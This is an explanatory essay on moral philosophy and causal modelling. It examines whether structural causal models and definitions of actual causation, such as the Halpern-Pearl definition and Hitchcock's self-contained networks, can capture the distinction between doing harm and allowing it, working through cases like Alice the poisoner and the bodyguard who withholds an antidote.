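# Formalizing the doing versus allowing distinction with structural causal models

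## What is the difference between doing and allowing harm, and why write it as a causal model?

A person does harm to someone else when her own conduct brings it about, and allows harm when it comes from another source and she could have prevented it but did not. Many people think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and moral philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether they are right. Some of the more recent work uses structural causal models to try to define the distinction precisely enough to compute. These models are systems of variables and equations that economists, epidemiologists and computer scientists use to work out what would follow from an action.

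A simple case illustrates the distinction and much of the difficulty with it. Alice poisons a man's drink. His bodyguard has an antidote but doesn't give it to him, and the man drinks and dies. He would have lived if either Alice had left the drink alone or the bodyguard had given him the antidote. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, presented the case as "Omission", with an unnamed assassin. Colombo (2018), in *The Doing/Allowing Distinction*, retold it with Alice as the assassin and took the natural verdict to be that Alice did harm while the bodyguard merely allowed it.

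### The doctrine of doing and allowing

The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, illustrates it with a mountain rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital. On the way she sees a third man, Charlie, stuck in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to free him, the other two will die. It seems permissible for her to drive on. Now suppose the boulder is blocking the road, and she can only get through in time by pushing it onto Charlie. That seems impermissible, even though one man dies and two live in both cases. According to the doctrine, saving the two men justifies letting Charlie die but not killing him.

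"Harder to justify" is a narrower claim than "worse". *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts the philosopher Warren Quinn's comparison of two rights of privacy. Police need less justification than a neighbor does to enter a home without permission, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, the graver wrong. Similarly, a bodyguard who withheld the antidote for no good reason may deserve as much blame as Alice. The doctrine concerns the reasons that could justify their conduct. If a second poisoned person needed the only dose, for example, that might justify the bodyguard's conduct but would do much less to justify Alice's.

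If the doctrine is false, anyone who accepts that doctors may sometimes let a patient die has no ground for objecting when doctors kill a patient in the same circumstances. Woollard argues that giving up the doctrine would force a radical revision of ordinary morality, which allows people to let strangers die for the sake of personal projects but not to kill strangers for them. Either people could kill to protect their projects, or they would have to make constant sacrifices to save strangers.

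Colombo separates two questions that these arguments tend to run together. The descriptive question is where the line between doing and allowing lies, and the moral question is whether it matters which side of the line a piece of conduct falls on. Without this separation, "killing" could be defined as "causing death wrongfully", which would make killing worse than letting die by definition. Such a definition would also be false to ordinary usage, since people speak of killing in self-defense without implying a wrong, and of parents who let their children starve without implying an excuse.

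The distinction between doing and allowing harm also differs from the distinctions between intended and unintended harm and between certain and uncertain harm. A driver who accidentally hits and kills a pedestrian has done harm without intending it, while a man who watches a child drown in order to inherit has intentionally allowed harm. Similarly, a poisoner whose doses had a one-in-five chance of failing has still killed the victim, while someone who alone could have watered a plant and didn't has allowed it to die, even though this made its death certain.

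### Informal ways of drawing the line

Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article on abortion opened the contemporary debate, thought of a harm as the end of a sequence of events and asked how the agent is related to that sequence. An agent may initiate it, sustain it when it would otherwise have stopped, enable it by removing a barrier that would have halted it, or forbear to prevent it. Foot counts the first two as doing harm and the last two as allowing it. Alice initiates the sequence that ends in the man's death, and the bodyguard forbears to prevent it. On this account, an agent can allow harm by acting, as when someone knocks the antidote out of the bodyguard's hand as she holds it out and so only enables the death. An agent can also do harm by failing to act. Foot's example is an actor who fails to turn up, which generally spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to go badly.

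*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* explains that the weak point is the idea that an allowed sequence runs independently of the agent. Independence cannot just mean that the threat existed before the agent's behavior. Quinn described a man who regularly refuels his elderly neighbor's furnace and one day rushes off to save some friends instead. He allows the neighbor to die, though it would be odd to say that the neighbor was in danger before the man left. Independence also cannot mean that the agent's behavior made no difference, because in the usual case of allowing harm, the victim would have been safe if the agent had behaved otherwise. Foot did not say what else it might mean.

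On Quinn's account, an agent does harm when her most direct contribution to the harm is an action, and allows harm when it is an inaction. To see why "most direct" matters, suppose the bodyguard is reading a newspaper while the man drinks. Reading is an action, but it contributes to the death only by explaining why she did not give him the antidote. Her most direct contribution is not giving it to him, which is an inaction. The account sorts ordinary cases well, but it presupposes that one can already tell an action from an inaction, and Quinn gave little guidance on how to do so. Jonathan Bennett made this complaint. The rescue worker case illustrates the problem, because one could describe her pushing the boulder as a failure to leave it where it was.

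Bennett tried to draw the distinction without the notion of action. In outline, his test is based on all the ways the agent could have moved at the time, and it requires no moral judgment. If most of those movements would not have led to the harm, her relevance to it is positive, which corresponds roughly to doing. Otherwise her relevance is negative, which corresponds to allowing. Alice's relevance is positive because only a narrow range of movements would have put poison in the glass. If she had sat down, waved, gone home or ordered her own drink, the man would have lived. The bodyguard's relevance is negative because the man would still have died if the bodyguard had done any of those things.

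Quinn found two cases in which the test gives the reverse of the intuitive classification. In the first, dust will settle on a circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill unless Henry moves. Nearly any movement would save Bill, so if Henry stays still his relevance to the death is positive, although he seems only to have let Bill die. In the second, a motion detector will set off the bomb if Henry moves at all. Nearly every way of behaving now leads to the death, so if Henry waves an arm his relevance is negative, although he seems to have killed Bill. Bennett answered that people wrongly take stillness as a mark of allowing because the two usually go together, and that stillness can kill: an agent who finds himself sitting on someone's chest and stays there until she suffocates has hardly just let her die. This answer has some force against the first case but less against the second, where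 Henry's movement sets off the explosion and it is very hard to believe that he merely allowed the death.

Other philosophers have considered cruder tests, based on what would have happened if the agent had never existed or had lost the power to act. Shelly Kagan used a story about two princes against the first of these. The younger squanders his inheritance and starves when the elder, now king, refuses to feed him. Had the king never existed, the younger brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, yet the king plainly lets him die rather than killing him. Like Bennett's, these tests settle what an agent did by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The causal models below make the same kind of comparison more rigorously.

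### Does the line matter?

The best-known argument that the distinction does not matter morally in itself comes from James Rachels, who in 1975 described two men with the same motive. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to secure an inheritance. Jones goes to the bathroom meaning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and watches him drown. Rachels thought Smith's conduct was no worse than Jones's. Since the cases differ only in that Smith kills the boy and Jones lets him die, he concluded that this difference has no moral weight of its own.

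Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, showed why the conclusion does not follow. Rachels's inference assumes that a factor that matters in any case matters in every case, and by the same reasoning the two mountain rescue cases would prove the opposite. Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* adds that a motive as repellent as Jones's may obscure everything else in the comparison. Quinn's point about justification also applies. Neither man has any justification, so comparing them cannot show whether one kind of conduct needs more justification than the other.

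Bennett's denial is more fundamental, and so is Kagan's own. Both held that no analysis can match how people sort cases and also identify something worth caring about. On Bennett's analysis, Alice and the bodyguard differ only in how many of the movements available to them would have led to the death, and it is hard to see why anyone should care about that number. He granted that harms most ways of behaving would avoid are usually easy to avoid, and that how easy a harm is to avoid does matter. But he thought that when the difficulty is the same, there is no moral difference.

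Foot and Quinn tried to explain the moral difference between doing and allowing harm in terms of rights. On their view, doing harm violates a right against interference, while allowing harm violates at most a right to aid, which is weaker. Quinn argued that rights against interference must be stronger because, if others were permitted to destroy a man's body whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would belong to the community and not to him. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this shows the need for some strong set of rights, but not for this one in particular. Woollard replies that doing harm imposes on what belongs to the victim, whereas a duty to prevent harm puts what belongs to the agent at the victim's disposal, so real ownership requires protection from both.

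The dispute is still open, and a formal definition of doing harm would bear on it without settling it. Bennett analyzes the distinction and finds nothing of moral interest in his analysis, so his argument is only as strong as the claim that no better analysis exists.

### Constraints and consequences

Someone who accepts the doctrine will usually want to express it as a constraint, a rule that forbids a kind of act even when the act would have the best consequences. Other rules rank outcomes instead. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) gives the standard statement of one such rule, act utilitarianism, under which an action is impermissible if some other available action has better consequences overall. In the rescue worker's first case, driving on leads to one death and stopping leads to two. In the second, pushing the boulder leads to one death and holding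 back leads to two. The numbers are the same, so a rule based only on the number of deaths must treat the two cases alike. A constraint against doing harm forbids pushing the boulder but not driving on.

A ranking of outcomes cannot reproduce the constraint by treating killings as especially bad. Suppose Alice could stop two other poisoners, each about to kill someone, by poisoning one innocent man. If the aim is to minimize killings, she should poison him, since one killing is fewer than two, but the constraint forbids it. Woollard, in *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist*, describes the underlying difference as one between respecting a value and promoting it, and argues that nobody can state a theory that departs from consequentialism without drawing this distinction. Stating the constraint therefore requires a way to identify which harms would be a given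 agent's own doing.

A constraint also doesn't settle which of the permitted options to choose. For that, an agent needs some view of how each would turn out. The rescue worker who may not push the boulder must still decide whether to wait, turn back or look for another road. Most people who accept constraints therefore need both kinds of assessment, and there is a practical reason to compute them from a single model. Suppose a decision procedure forecasts consequences with one model and enforces its constraints with a separate list of forbidden acts. The list includes poisoning a drink but not leaving an unlabeled bottle of poison where the cook keeps the vinegar, although the forecasting model already predicts the death that would follow. A constraint defined over the forecasting model could at least be based on the relevant facts.

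In Hitchcock's account, a causal model of a poisoning lets us predict whether the victim will survive, given what the other people do, and work out which changes would have saved him. Judgments about what caused the death come later, when people ask whose conduct was responsible. The predictions are enough to rank outcomes, but applying the constraint requires making something like that later judgment in advance.

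*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) uses models with variables for actions, consequences and background conditions. Each model also records which people an action or consequence affects, and whether for good or ill. The paper defines the causal relation that its moral rule requires by altering the same model and seeing what changes. Whether a definition of this sort can pick out doing harm in particular depends on what the models contain.

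### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables and a set of equations. Each variable has at least two possible values, which represent ways that some part of the situation could be. For instance, a variable might be 1 if the man dies and 0 if he does not. In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald divides the variables into exogenous ones, whose values are given, and endogenous ones, whose values depend on other variables. Each endogenous variable has exactly one equation, with the variable on the left and a function of its direct causes on the right. No variable may depend on itself, even indirectly. The values of the exogenous variables make up the context, which together with the equations determines a single value for each endogenous variable.

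The variables in a causal model must follow some rules. The values of a single variable must exclude each other, as dying and surviving do, and together cover every possibility. Different variables must stand for distinct things, so that any combination of their values at least makes sense. A model with one variable for "the man dies" and another for "the man dies of poison" breaks the last rule, because nobody can die of poison without dying.

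Unlike an algebraic equation, an equation in such a model has a direction, which is defined by what happens under interventions. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant, leaving all the other equations unchanged, and recomputing. If Y = X, setting X to 0 makes Y 0 as well, but setting Y to 0 leaves X unchanged, because the intervention removes the equation that linked them. This matches how people normally reason about what would have happened. For example, if a miracle had kept the poisoned man alive, Alice would still have poisoned his drink.

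Lawyers test for but-for dependence by asking whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's conduct. To define it in a causal model, suppose that X = x and Y = y in a given context. Then Y = y depends on X = x if intervening to set X to some other value x′ would change the value of Y. Hitchcock calls this relation counterfactual dependence. It is the simplest way to use a model to judge a particular case, and checking it requires only evaluating the equations.

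### Alice and the bodyguard in equations

Three variables are enough for the poisoning. Let A = 1 if Alice poisons the drink and 0 if she does not. Let B = 1 if the bodyguard gives the antidote and 0 if she does not. Let D = 1 if the man dies and 0 if he lives. He dies if there is poison and no antidote, so the equation for D is

D = A and not-B,

or in arithmetic, D = A × (1 − B). The context is A = 1 and B = 0. McDonald's way of writing a context, as a constant equation for each exogenous variable, allows interventions on A and B just as on any other variable. The equation gives four possible results.

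| Alice poisons (A) | Bodyguard gives antidote (B) | Man dies (D) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | what happened |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | intervention on A alone |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | intervention on B alone |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | intervention on both |

In the actual case, D = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. If A is set to 0 and B is left alone, D = 0 × (1 − 0) = 0, so the death depends on the poisoning. If B is set to 1 and A is left alone, D = 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the death depends just as much on the withheld antidote. Dependence alone therefore can't distinguish doing harm from allowing it, because it puts both women in the same category. Hitchcock points out that the two stories still strike people as different, even though the death depends equally on both women's conduct. The poisoning seems to explain the death by itself, whereas the bodyguard's restraint seems to explain it only once we know about the poison.

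That impression accurately describes how people think, but the equation does not support it, because each woman's conduct depends equally on the other's to make a difference. The antidote matters only if the drink is poisoned, since with A = 0 the man lives whatever the bodyguard does. The poison, in turn, matters only if nobody gives the antidote, since he lives whatever Alice does when B = 1.

One solution is to deny that an absence causes the outcomes that depend on it. Alice would then cause the death, the bodyguard would merely fail to stop it, and doing harm would mean causing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that people are often responsible for what they allow, such as the death of a houseplant they forgot to water, and that most current theories of causation count the failure to water it as a cause. Formal work has also treated omissions as causes. *Formalizing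 Kantian Ethics* (2026), for example, uses a single causal operator for doing an action and for omitting it, while noting that philosophers still dispute whether omissions are causes.

Some theories exclude absences by treating causation as the physical transfer of something like energy or momentum. These theories distinguish Alice from the bodyguard because Alice sends poison into the man's body and the bodyguard sends nothing. Colombo finds two problems with this approach. First, it treats the bodyguard's restraint the same as the behavior of a stranger brushing his teeth in another town, although she stood there with the antidote and he had no part in the matter. Second, many clear cases of killing involve no transfer of the required kind. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that a bullet through the heart kills by cutting off the supply of oxygen to the brain, so a strict transfer theory would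 group the gunman with the bodyguard.

The symmetry in the model also goes beyond but-for dependence. We can replace B with a variable C that is 1 if the bodyguard withholds the antidote and 0 if she gives it. The same situation is then described by the equation D = A and C, with A = 1 and C = 1. Swapping A and C leaves this model unchanged. Any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values, and does not depend on which outcome is labeled 1, must therefore treat the poisoning and the withholding alike. This holds for the more elaborate definitions of an actual cause as well as the simple one. To distinguish Alice from the bodyguard, a definition needs further information, such as which values of the variables are normal.

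Hitchcock gives a variant that makes this lack of information clear. Alice poisons the drink as before, but there is no bodyguard, and the poison kills the man only because his digestion works and carries it into his blood. Let B = 0 if his digestion works and 1 if it does not. The equation is again D = A and not-B, and the context is again A = 1 and B = 0. The death depends on his digestion exactly as it depended on the bodyguard, although nobody would ask whether his digestion killed him or merely let him die.

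## Do better definitions of causation draw the line?

But-for dependence puts Alice and the bodyguard in the same category. It also fails when two poisoners each put a lethal dose in the drink, because the man's death depends on neither dose when either one alone would have killed him. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed more careful definitions of an actual cause to handle such cases. If one of these definitions counted Alice but not the bodyguard as a cause of the death, a constraint against doing harm could forbid being an actual cause of harm.

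### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the most influential of these definitions in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The result, known as the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, applies to a particular model and context. Let X stand for one or more variables whose actual values are x, and let φ be a statement about the outcome, such as "the man dies". As Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, set it out, X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

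- AC1. X = x and φ are both true in the context.
- AC2. There are alternative values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that setting X to x′ while holding every variable in W at its actual value makes φ false.
- AC3. X is minimal, meaning that no smaller selection of its variables satisfies AC2.

AC2 is the but-for test, except that it holds W fixed so that the test doesn't miss a cause because of a backup that never came into play. When W is empty, the two tests are the same. AC3 removes irrelevant detail. Without it, "Alice poisoned the drink and hummed" would be a cause of the death whenever "Alice poisoned the drink" was.

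Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, restate the definition as a contrast. X = x rather than x′ is a cause of φ rather than φ′, where φ′ is incompatible with φ, if three conditions hold: X = x and φ are both true; setting X to x′ while holding some variables W at their actual values makes φ′ true; and X is minimal. The contrast matters when a variable has more than two values. Suppose the bodyguard could read a newspaper, whistle or give the antidote, and she reads. Her reading rather than giving the antidote caused the man to die rather than live, but her reading rather than whistling did not, since he would have died either way. An event is a cause in the ordinary sense if it is a cause under at least one such contrast, so her reading is a cause of his death.

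### Applying it to the poisoning

In the model of the poisoning, D = A × (1 − B), the death depends on both Alice's act (A = 1) and the bodyguard's omission (B = 0), so AC2 holds for each with W empty. AC1 holds because both happened and the man died, and AC3 holds because each is the value of a single variable. Alice's act and the bodyguard's omission are therefore each an actual cause of the death.

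This result follows from the modified definition. Whenever an outcome depends on a single variable, AC2 holds with W empty, so the definition keeps every cause that the but-for test finds and can only add others. Beckers and colleagues accept that the lack of an action can be a cause, and use this to explain how someone who breaks a promise to water a neighbor's plants could cause harm.

A rule against causing harm, read this way, forbids failing to prevent any harm that one could have prevented. In some cases it forbids every available option. If the mountain rescue worker drives on, she is a cause of Charlie's death, because he would have lived if she had stopped. If she stops, she is a cause of the deaths of the two men in her car, who would have lived if she had driven on. The rule forbids both choices, whereas the doctrine of doing and allowing was supposed to explain why she may drive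 on.

### Two stories with the same equations

There is a limit to what any definition of causation can do with equations and values alone. McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* illustrates this with two stories that fit the same model. In the first, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a window, the rocks arrive at the same moment, and the window breaks. In the second, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison the King's coffee. The King's bodyguard, who compulsively puts antidote in it every morning, has already done so, and the King survives.

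| | The two rocks | The King's coffee |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | Suzy throws | the assassin adds no poison |
| Y = 1 | Billy throws | the bodyguard adds antidote |
| Z = 1 | the window breaks | the King survives |
| Equation | Z = max(X, Y) | Z = max(X, Y) |
| Context | X = 1, Y = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1 |

It is natural to call each throw a cause of the breakage, although McDonald admits that intuitions about such ties are not very vivid. It is much less natural to say that the antidote saved the King, since there was no poison for it to act on. Yet the models represent both Billy's throw and the antidote as Y = 1.

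Under the modified definition, neither X = 1 nor Y = 1 passes AC2 on its own, because setting either variable to 0 leaves Z = 1. Setting both to 0 gives Z = 0, so X = 1 and Y = 1 together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern remarked in 2015 that what people ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes in this sense. Counting the parts as causes gives the right answer about Billy but the wrong one about the antidote, and not counting them gives the reverse.

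Other definitions have the same problem. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) make the same comparison using the 2005 version, with a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough to start. They conclude that any definition based only on the structural equations must give matching answers in the two cases. Such a definition also could not classify the bodyguard as letting the poisoned man die without classifying the man's digestion the same way.

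### Adding what is normal

Several of the people who noticed this problem, including Hitchcock, Halpern and the philosopher Ned Hall, concluded that a causal model needs further information about which values are defaults and which are deviant. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) combined the Halpern-Pearl definition with a theory of defaults. In the version that he and Hitchcock describe, a world is a complete assignment of values to the variables. Each world has a rank, with 0 for the most normal worlds and higher numbers for less normal ones. An alternative world can show that something was a cause only if it is at least as normal as the actual world.

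The idea comes partly from psychology, where Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller observed that people find it easier to imagine undoing an exceptional event than a routine one. A man who leaves work at his usual time and gets home late because of unusual traffic will blame the traffic, not the time he left.

For the King's coffee, Halpern and Hitchcock give rank 0 to worlds with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to worlds with one of them, and rank 2 to worlds with both. The 2005 definition lets W take values it did not actually have, so a world with poison and no antidote, in which the King dies, can be used to show that the antidote mattered. Halpern and Hitchcock exclude this world because they consider it less normal than the actual one, which has antidote and no poison. But their ranking puts both worlds at 1, so the rule as they state it allows the comparison and the antidote still counts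 as a cause. Their *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) avoids the tie by allowing some worlds to be incomparable. A world with only poison and a world with only antidote depart from normal in different ways, so neither is at least as normal as the other, and the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

This ordering also separates Alice from the other bodyguard, who withheld the antidote. The actual drink had poison and no antidote. Without Alice's act, it would have had neither, which is more normal, so her act is a cause. If the bodyguard had added the antidote, the drink would have had both, which is less normal, so her omission is not a cause.

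However, the result depends on treating the absence of an antidote as normal even when the drink contains poison and the bodyguard has the cure. Halpern and Hitchcock's hospital example suggests a different ranking. Billy is ill, and only one of the hospital's 100 doctors is assigned to treat him. She forgets, and none of the others steps in. Worlds in which the assigned doctor treats Billy have rank 1 (most normal), worlds in which nobody does, including the actual world, have rank 2, and worlds in which another doctor does have rank 3. The assigned doctor's omission is a cause of Billy's still being sick because treatment by her would have been more normal than what happened. The other 99 doctors' omissions are not causes because treatment by any of them would have been less normal.

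That result is sensible, but it separates omissions that breach a duty from omissions that do not. The responsible doctor still only allowed Billy to remain ill. If a bodyguard's job also makes giving the antidote normal, then she and Alice are both causes of the man's death.

Halpern and Hitchcock worry that rankings give modelers too much freedom, since anyone can defeat a causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every alternative that would support it. They answer that the choice of ranking is limited by psychological research, which suggests that people's sense of what is normal depends on frequency, moral judgments, institutional policies, and how organs and machines are supposed to work. In one experiment they cite, participants read about a department that allowed administrative assistants, but not professors, to take pens. The participants were more likely to treat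 a professor's taking a pen as a cause than an assistant's.

This evidence makes the rankings less arbitrary, but it also makes them harder to use in a constraint. If whether the bodyguard caused the death depends on whether she had a duty to prevent it, the constraint presupposes a moral judgment about her omission instead of supplying one. McDonald also objects that norms of different kinds can conflict, and nobody has said how to weigh them. And if rules about who may take pens help determine what caused what, McDonald argues, causation is no longer independent of what people think.

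### Ruling out unsuitable models

McDonald's alternative is to leave norms out and blame the model. An accurate model can still be unsuitable for working out what caused what, or in the philosophers' term, not apt. The three-variable model of the King's coffee leaves out whether the antidote neutralizes any poison. Let N = 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Neutralization requires both poison and antidote, and the King survives if there is no poison or the antidote neutralizes it, so

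N = min(1 − X, Y) and Z = max(X, N).

In the actual case, N = min(0, 1) = 0 and Z = max(1, 0) = 1. Setting Y to 0 changes neither value. The antidote is also no longer part of a larger cause. Setting X to 0 while holding N at its actual value of 0 gives Z = max(0, 0) = 0, so the assassin's restraint is a cause by itself, and AC3 excludes the combination of restraint and antidote. McDonald uses an earlier definition of Hitchcock's and also finds that the antidote is not a cause.

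Adding a variable would seem ad hoc without a general rule for when to do so. McDonald's rule, Evident Mediation, requires a model to include any variable that would partially mediate between two of its existing variables, provided the model would remain accurate. A model can safely omit a variable that fully mediates, such as one for Suzy's rock hitting the window. That variable would replace her throw in the equation for the window, because once we know whether the rock hit, it no longer matters whether she threw it. N only partially mediates, because it joins X in the equation for Z without replacing it. The three-variable model is therefore apt for the two rocks but not for the coffee.

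This is a good answer to the problem of the matching stories, but it doesn't help with Alice and the bodyguard. Adding neutralization to their model gives N = A × B and D = A × (1 − N). If the bodyguard gives the antidote, N = 1 × 1 = 1 and D = 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, so her omission is still a cause. No further variable could change this, because the man would have lived if she had given him the antidote. Every accurate model that includes her choice must imply this, and under the modified definition that is enough to make her omission a cause. McDonald does not intend Evident Mediation to solve the problem of omissions.

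Another proposal does address omissions. Some philosophers hold that a model should represent only serious possibilities. McDonald's survey uses the example of the Queen, whose failure to water someone else's plants would otherwise count as a cause of the plants' death. If her watering them was never a serious possibility, an apt model has no variable for it. The proposal is controversial, partly because it is unclear whether anything but human interests determines which possibilities are serious. Even if accepted, it would excuse distant strangers but not the bodyguard, who was present and had the antidote.

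It can also be hard to tell whether a model is apt. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) applies the original Halpern-Pearl definition to diagrams of how component failures combine. It gives two logically equivalent models that have different actual causes, even though the only difference between them is that one has an extra variable, defined as the conjunction of two others. McDonald suggests looking for obvious missing variables and checking whether the model's verdicts match intuition, but concedes that relying on intuition is not ideal. Relying on intuition is a particular drawback for a constraint, which is most useful where people's intuitions are uncertain or conflict.

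Adding the variable N doesn't resolve every case either. Suppose the King's bodyguard accidentally spills antidote into the coffee. The assassin has an obligation to poison the King but doesn't want to kill him, and adds the poison only because she has seen the spill. Even with N in the model, the antidote is a cause of the King's survival, although it removed only a threat that it had itself brought about. McDonald is willing to accept this verdict, but grants that theories with a normative ingredient have an advantage for people who won't accept it.

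### How unsettled the definition remains

Halpern wrote in 2015 that he knew of no convincing argument that any definition of actual causation is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) still calls a universal mathematical definition elusive, and cites authors who have given up looking for a single one.

The philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have proposed seven definitions in seven papers since 2020, which they divide among three approaches. The counterfactual test is whether the outcome would have failed to occur without the cause. The regularity test is whether the cause belongs to a set of actual conditions that is just sufficient for the outcome, given the laws. Their latest definition, from 2025, uses a third approach, which they call factual difference-making. The test is whether the outcome follows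 when the cause is added to a partial description that leaves open whether either occurred. They consider the factual and regularity approaches more plausible than the counterfactual one.

Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, proves that their latest definition is equivalent both to one of their regularity accounts and to a counterfactual account. The main step in the second proof is to show that the factual and counterfactual versions are equivalent. Both require that the partial description and the cause together imply the outcome. The factual version also requires that the description alone not imply it, whereas the counterfactual version requires that the description and the absence of the cause together not imply it.

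These requirements are equivalent. If the outcome follows from the description both when we add that the cause was present and when we add that it was absent, then it follows from the description alone. Conversely, if it follows from the description alone, it still follows when we add that the cause was absent. The two definitions therefore give the same result in every case, so no example can be a reason to prefer one over the other.

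Beckers also finds that Andreas and Günther changed how they explain their main examples. In one, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. In the other, an engineer chooses between two railway tracks that rejoin before the station. Andreas and Günther hold that the trainee caused the death and the engineer did not cause the train's arrival. At first they explained the difference through the structure of the equations. Their later accounts rely on a further condition, roughly that one may set aside an independent background fact only if it is deviant. The supervisor's intention to kill violates a moral norm, so one may set it aside, and the trainee's shot is then a cause of the death.

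Beckers continues the story in a hospital, where a trainee surgeon saves the victim while a supervisor stands ready to operate if the trainee loses her nerve. The structure is the same, but this supervisor intends what morality requires. Under the later accounts, we therefore can't set that intention aside, which implies that the trainee surgeon did not cause the patient to survive. Beckers finds it more plausible that both trainees caused their outcomes, which seems right.

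Halpern and Pass define causation without structural equations. Their definition works in any framework that specifies what would have been true under a supposition. Relative to a chosen language, A is a cause of B if both are true, A satisfies a minimality condition like AC3, and the language contains some true statement C such that B would have been false if C had been true and A false. This allows causes that the earlier definition cannot handle, such as disjunctions and facts about what someone believes. But they also prove that the new definition agrees with the modified one when the language contains only conjunctions of statements about the values of variables. The bodyguard's omission therefore remains a cause. If Alice had poisoned the drink and the bodyguard had given the antidote, the man would have lived.

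### What this means for a constraint

A constraint against causing death has to either forbid an act or not, so disagreements about causes become disagreements about what people may do. Suppose the trainee assassin's backup is a police marksman who is justified in shooting the same man if the trainee does not. The marksman's intention violates no norm, so under Andreas and Günther's later accounts the trainee's shot is not a cause of the death, and the constraint does not forbid it. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition the shot is a cause, because the death depends on it once we hold fixed that the marksman did not fire. It is hard to accept that the trainee's shot could be exempt from the constraint because someone else was ready to fire for a good reason.

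Settling such disputes would not resolve the bodyguard case. We can reasonably say that the man died partly because she withheld the antidote, and a definition of causation that includes her omission may be a good one. But doing harm is a narrower notion than causation, so the same definition should not be expected to capture both. Only the ordering of worlds by normality distinguished her from Alice, and only on the assumption that withholding the antidote was normal.

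## Can the normal course of events separate doing from allowing?

Ranking whole worlds by normality mixes habits, rules and duties into a single judgment. A narrower idea of normality may suit a constraint better. A healthy man goes on living unless something happens to him, and a bodyguard sitting in a chair stays there unless she gets up. Alice interrupts this normal course of events when she poisons the drink, but the bodyguard doesn't interrupt it when she stays in her chair. Hitchcock makes the idea precise with what he calls self-contained networks, which Colombo uses to define doing and allowing harm.

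### Default and deviant values

Hitchcock divides the values of each variable into default and deviant ones. A default value is the one we would expect if we knew of no intervening cause. It usually represents a state that lasts until something disturbs it, and we rely on science or common sense to identify such states. In Newtonian physics, for example, an object keeps its velocity when no force acts on it, but not its acceleration. By common sense, being alive is also a state that lasts until something disturbs it.

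Hitchcock's rule of thumb for human conduct is that people tend to regard behavior that requires voluntary bodily movement as deviant, and behavior compatible with keeping still as the default. Poisoning a drink and giving an antidote are therefore both deviant. In the model of the poisoning, all three variables have the default value 0, meaning that Alice leaves the drink alone, the bodyguard does not give the antidote, and the man lives.

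This physical reading of "default" is attractive for a constraint because it doesn't depend on what anyone ought to do, but it still leaves some room for choice. A physiologist, who knows how much work a body does to stay alive, might treat death as the default. The default can also depend on how a story begins. In a model of Jesus raising Lazarus, Lazarus is dead by default at the end because he was dead at the start.

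### Self-contained networks

Leibniz held that nothing happens without a sufficient reason. Hitchcock's principle of sufficient reason is weaker, because only deviant values need a reason. If all the direct causes of a variable take default values, so does the variable. He doesn't require every model to satisfy the principle, since models always leave something out. He uses it to pick out the parts of a model that need no outside explanation.

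The causal network connecting X to Y consists of X, Y and every variable that lies on a path of direct causes from X to Y. Such a network is self-contained if and only if each variable in it that has direct causes in the network meets this condition:

- When all its direct causes inside the network take default values, and its direct causes outside the network keep their actual values, the variable takes a default value.

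In the poisoning, D = A × (1 − B), with A = 1 and B = 0. The network connecting A to D contains only those two variables, so B keeps its actual value of 0. With A at its default, D = 0 × (1 − 0) = 0, which is D's default, so the network is self-contained. For the network connecting B to D, A keeps its actual value of 1. With B at its default, D = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, which is deviant, so this network is not self-contained. We have to mention the poison to explain why the man died even though the bodyguard did nothing unusual.

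The defaults break the symmetry between the two women. If C = 1 means withholding the antidote, A and C are no longer interchangeable in the equation D = A and C, because A defaults to 0 and C defaults to 1.

Hitchcock was trying to explain judgments about causation, not to define doing harm. He mainly argues that people's causal judgments closely follow but-for dependence when the network is self-contained. When it is not, he calls the dependence "parasitic". The bodyguard's omission, for example, matters only because of a process that Alice began. Hitchcock takes no position on whether parasitic dependence is causation, so we can use his distinction to separate the two women without first deciding whether omissions are causes.

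### Colombo's definitions

Colombo turns this into a pair of definitions:

- An action amounts to doing harm if the harmful outcome counterfactually depends on it within a self-contained network.
- An action amounts to allowing harm if the harmful outcome counterfactually depends on it within a network that is not self-contained.

"Action" here includes omissions. The man's death depends on each woman's action, but only Alice's network is self-contained, so Alice does harm and the bodyguard allows it.

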